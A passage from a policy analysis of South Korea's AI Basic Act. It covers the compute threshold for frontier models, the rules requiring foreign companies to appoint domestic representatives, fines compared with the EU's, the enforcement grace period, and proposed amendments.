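These duties fall on the company that trained the model, but a company that substantially modifies the system may take them on. Eichen lists building the model into a high-impact system as one such change. A start-up that puts a covered model into an automated hiring tool could therefore become responsible for the safety of a model it did not train and cannot inspect. The ministry should limit the start-up's responsibility to the risks that its own changes create.

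### Whether any model qualifies

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in the world met the 10^26 standard but that it expected some would soon, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. In January 2026, Jie reported that the government still believed no existing model met the criteria. No model is publicly known to have qualified since then. This is weak evidence that none has, because Article 32 requires developers to file with the ministry but does not require anyone to publish the filings.

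The January position was already hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Park cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. Both models came out in 2025. Park cautions that these estimates are speculative, and the ministry may not have accepted them. If it did, it must have thought the models failed one of the other two criteria, which would be surprising because both were among the leading models when they came out.

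Min argues that the threshold, ten times the EU's, is too high, and sees it as part of a deliberate effort to make the law largely symbolic. The ministry says it followed international practice. It took the number from a US national security memorandum, and its deputy minister, Kim Kyeong-man, described the approach as "the most basic level of global consensus". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10^26, but it was revoked in January 2025 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). But California's law on frontier models, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same number (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

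The threshold is therefore defensible for a law aimed only at the very largest models, but the way Korea uses it is harder to defend. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, but the developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. In Korea, Article 32 does not apply to a model below 10^26, however dangerous it is, and a model above the threshold can still be exempt under the other two criteria. Park adds that training computation is becoming a poorer guide to ability, because newer models also gain from doing more computation when they answer a question.

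The EU also requires more. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Korea has no equivalent for models below its threshold. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that none outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Korea's Act requires risk assessment but does not mention model evaluation. Its 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents is more specific than the EU statute's wording.

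South Korea was the first country to impose safety duties for the largest models. Korean officials called the duties a world first, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models already applied, and California's law had taken effect three weeks earlier.

### Bills on dangerous models and AI agents

On 3 August 2026, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the government designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 reports that the sponsors consider the current law too general to deal with high-risk models and the cyberattacks they could enable. The bill would address the main flaw in Article 32 by letting the government act on the danger a model poses even if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. It would also give officials a lot of discretion, so developers would need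 published criteria and a way to challenge a designation.

On 25 June, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 others introduced a bill on AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. The bill would require operators to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when it connects to outside systems. An agent that books travel with a customer's credit card could do considerable damage even if it ran on a model far too small for Article 32 to cover. A July bill from Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, takes a similar approach to public bodies, which would have to review security before using AI, control its access to their systems and prevent it from leaking public data.

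## Foreign companies, enforcement and the pressure to amend

The AI Basic Act also covers companies abroad, which the science ministry cannot easily inspect. Article 36 therefore requires some foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea that deals with the ministry for them. Korea's telecommunications and privacy laws already have similar rules, as Lee Su-kyung, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026).

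### Who must appoint a representative

The rule covers AI business operators that have no address or place of business in Korea. Under the decree, an operator must appoint a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
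- It had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order, which is an order to stop or put right a violation.

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Companies convert their revenue into won at the year's average exchange rate, and Lee Su-kyung warns that a currency movement alone could therefore push a company over a threshold.

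Only the user threshold refers to Korea. Suppose an American software company earns 2 trillion won worldwide, including 50 million won from Korean subscribers to its AI writing assistant. It needs a representative because of its global revenue, even though it has few Korean customers. A smaller competitor with 800,000 daily users in Korea and 8 billion won in AI revenue does not need one.

The representative's three tasks are to submit the safety results that Article 32 requires for high-performance AI, ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and help the company carry out its duties for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The representative can be a foreign national, but the ministry's help desk expects someone who can communicate well in Korean. The company must publish the representative's contact details online and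 report them to the ministry. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the violation as the company's own.

None of these tasks involves notices or labels, the duties most foreign companies are likely to have. The American company's writing assistant is generative AI but probably neither high-impact nor high-performance, so the company's representative would have almost nothing to do.

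### Objections to the thresholds

ITIF thinks the law should drop its company-size thresholds, which are based on revenue and users, and apply stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. Two of the representative's three tasks concern high-impact AI, which supports this argument. The EU's rule is closer to ITIF's proposal because it requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative, regardless of their revenue.

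But ITIF's trigger would cover almost no companies now, because in January the government knew of no domestic service that counted as high-impact. It would also miss the developers of the largest models, who have to file safety results. A better rule would require any foreign operator of high-impact or high-performance AI to appoint a representative. It would also keep the user threshold for popular chatbots and add labeling to the representative's tasks.

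Min makes the opposite complaint, that the thresholds exempt "all but the largest global tech giants". This is overstated, since a company can meet them with about $6.6 million in AI revenue.

The International Trade Administration does not object to the rule in its guide, even though a rule that applies only to foreign companies is an obvious target for a trade complaint. The agency calls the Korean law "flexible" compared with the EU's and advises American companies to plan for it before they enter the market.

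By 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had reported a representative to the ministry, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Asia Business Daily had reported almost a year earlier that OpenAI and Google would have to appoint one. The ministry planned to find out why the other companies were late, press them to report, and meet foreign AI companies before the end of the year.

### From a complaint to a fine

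Under Article 40, the ministry can demand documents from a company and inspect it when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint. If it finds a violation, it can issue a corrective order, and under Article 43 it can fine a company that disobeys. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry can fine two violations without first issuing an order: failing to give users advance notice and failing to appoint a representative.

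| Violation | First sanction | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine | Up to 30 million won |
| No domestic representative | Fine | 20 million won |
| No label on generated output or deepfakes | Corrective order | Up to 30 million won if the company disobeys |
| Neglect of the high-impact duties | Corrective order | Up to 30 million won if the company disobeys |
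| Neglect of the safety duties for high-performance AI | Corrective order | Up to 30 million won if the company disobeys |

Suppose a viewer complains that a video-making app exports realistic clips of a flood in Seoul without a label. The ministry investigates and orders the company to add one. If the company complies, it pays no fine, no matter how many unlabeled clips its customers have already posted. But if the company had also failed to tell users in advance that the app uses generative AI, the ministry could fine it for that immediately. These penalties seem backwards, because an unlabeled fake can deceive far more people than a missing notice in the terms of use.

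A foreign company fined for ignoring the order must also appoint a representative, whatever the company's size. If it fails to do so, it faces another fine of 20 million won. The decree sets the same amount for first and repeat violations, which Lee Su-kyung contrasts with the usual Korean practice of raising fines for repeat violations. ITIF had asked for higher penalties for serious or repeated violations.

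ITIF also wanted the decree to limit the ministry's demands to information strictly necessary for checking compliance, and to include confidentiality safeguards. This is reasonable because a developer's risk records can reveal a lot about how its product works.

### Fines in Korea and the EU

The maximum fine of 30 million won is worth about $20,000, and Min calls it nominal. The EU can fine a company that breaks its high-risk rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, the percentage gives:

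3% × 1 trillion won = 30 billion won

This is a thousand times the Korean maximum. The EU's ceiling for prohibited practices is higher still, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

Korea's maximum fine is a fixed sum, so it matters much more to small companies than to large ones. A fine of 30 million won is 3% of turnover for a start-up that turns over 1 billion won, the same share as in the EU example, but only 0.003% for the company that turns over 1 trillion won. The fines are therefore most likely to deter the small firms that the Act's subsidies are supposed to help.

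Complying could cost a large company more than the fine, which is at most 30 million won. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of €29,300 a year for each system under the EU Act, which is more than 30 million won. Korea's duties are lighter and presumably cheaper to meet, but a company that cared only about money might still choose to risk the fine. An order to suspend a popular service would be a much bigger threat, though the fine for defying that order is also at most 30 million won.

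The EU's larger fines for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU adopted its proposed delay in summer 2026, and 송 reports that the rules will now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Min expects serious oversight of AI in Korea to come from the Personal Information Protection Act instead, because it has an established enforcement agency. That could help a rejected loan applicant whose data a bank has processed, but it would do much less for people who depend on a water plant controlled by AI.

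### The grace period

The ministry is not yet imposing even these modest fines. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, but the ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from that date, during which it advises companies instead of punishing them. It said it would still investigate in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

Accounts of the grace period differ on whether the ministry has also suspended corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it has, while Park and the International Trade Administration mention only investigations and fines. The difference matters little in ordinary cases, because an order follows an investigation and the ministry has put most investigations on hold. It would matter more after a fatal accident, when the ministry would be free to investigate. If it found a dangerous violation, it would make no sense to let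 the company continue, so the ministry should state clearly that it can issue orders in such cases.

In April 2025, Hwang Jeong-a and 13 other lawmakers introduced a bill to postpone enforcement for three years, but Park writes that it failed to win support in the Assembly's science committee. In July the ministry denied that it had decided on a three-year delay. By September it was planning a grace period for fines, which would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents that Min quotes. ITIF was also asking for a transitional period with warnings instead of fines.

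In the December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean organization that supports start-ups, almost none of the firms felt ready. The sample was small, and firms may have felt unprepared as much because the ministry had not yet published its final guidelines as because the rules were demanding. The result is a good reason to give companies time, but a weaker reason to reduce their duties.

The delay also disadvantages people harmed by AI. Someone unfairly refused a loan would struggle to show that the case was exceptional enough to investigate, and an automated system could reject many more applicants before anyone noticed a pattern.

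### The first year

Inquiries to the help desk give some idea of what companies have found difficult. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online inquiries (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*), including 212 (46%) about the transparency duties and 117 (25%) about high-impact AI. One common complaint was about the extra notice that must accompany a hidden watermark, which removes much of the reason to choose one.

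There have been many questions about high-impact AI, even though the ministry thinks few systems qualify. Every operator has to check its own system, and the test depends on whether an effect is "significant". Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said people could reasonably disagree about what the word means. Seon wants the Act or another binding rule to define it more clearly, instead of leaving it to a ministry notice.

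Lawyers were still raising similar problems in November. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reported that Kang Ji-won of BKL said it was unclear who owed which duties. Kang also criticized the lack of adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was more positive. In October it called Korea's focus on guidance over punishment a useful example for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has an interest in light enforcement, and a year with almost no penalties cannot show how well companies comply when nobody is checking.

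The ministry has started revising its guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on operators' duties. It aims to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum grace period also ends in January, and the ministry does not appear to have announced an extension.

If the revision is late, the ministry could begin fining companies while it is still rewriting the guidelines they rely on. It should therefore extend the grace period for the high-impact duties until companies have had a few months to read the new guidelines. It has less reason to keep delaying fines for breaches of basic duties, such as telling users that a service uses AI or reporting a representative.

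### Plans to change the Act

New guidelines cannot fix problems in the Act itself, and the Strategy Council wants the ministry to amend it. Item 34 of the council's action plan calls the promotional provisions useful but says the regulatory ones "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency", in Park's translation. The council also thought developers should have had more time between the final rules and the date they took effect. It considered postponing the Act, but that would have required consulting the National Assembly, so it settled for a "second-best approach" of identifying what needed changing even after the Act was in force.

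Item 34 asks the ministry to revise the decree and guidelines in several ways:

- Exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category.
- Make clear who is responsible after someone substantially modifies a system.
- Reduce the duties of AI-using operators, especially those that apply once a system is in use.
- Simplify record-keeping and reporting, and fix requirements that are technically impractical.
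- Distinguish between kinds of users when deciding who should receive protection, explanations and notices.

The council also wants the Act to protect "affected persons" instead of "users", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. It wants the Act to specify how far developers are responsible for what other companies do with their AI, and it wants better transparency provisions.

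Under these changes, the law would protect the loan applicant in the earlier examples, and the bank would probably have duties as a deployer. But banks, hospitals and employers, which don't have these duties under the ministry's current interpretation, may well resist. The ministry has set up a task force to draft the amendment, and Park is unsure how much of Item 34 will survive.

Park's own proposals go further, with the science ministry eventually writing only high-level guidelines and other agencies adapting the laws for their own industries. International standards would replace the detailed duties for high-impact AI. When a developer loses control over how others use its system, the duty would pass to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In the loan example, the duty would usually fall on the bank if its staff approve every recommendation without reading the file, and on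 the developer if the training data was biased.

This is a sensible way to assign duties and would fit how companies use AI better than the current Act does. Relying on standards has a drawback, because the EU's technical standards for high-risk AI were still unfinished when Park wrote. Park also concedes that Korean agencies coordinate poorly and wants the Strategy Council to take the lead.

The legislative framework that the council adopted on 6 November 2026 puts amending existing laws ahead of writing new ones. Lawmakers and the government had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in the roughly 29 months to 19 October, 김 reports, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. That is about 4.7 times as many per month.

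Besides the planned legislation on defense and national security, the council left open the possibility of a separate law for areas such as AI data centers, where speed matters for competitiveness. The government will also legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives, safety or fundamental rights that existing laws cannot handle.

The council will check whether ministries follow the framework, but individual lawmakers can still introduce any bill. Several of the bills from summer 2026, including those on workplace AI and AI agents, would add duties to the Act.

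For companies, the framework favors clarifying existing rules over adding new duties. That will be hard to reconcile with Item 34, because protecting affected persons properly requires imposing some duties on the companies that make decisions about them. If the ministry changes "user" to "affected person" but leaves deployers out, a rejected loan applicant will have rights against the company that sold the software but not against the bank that used it.
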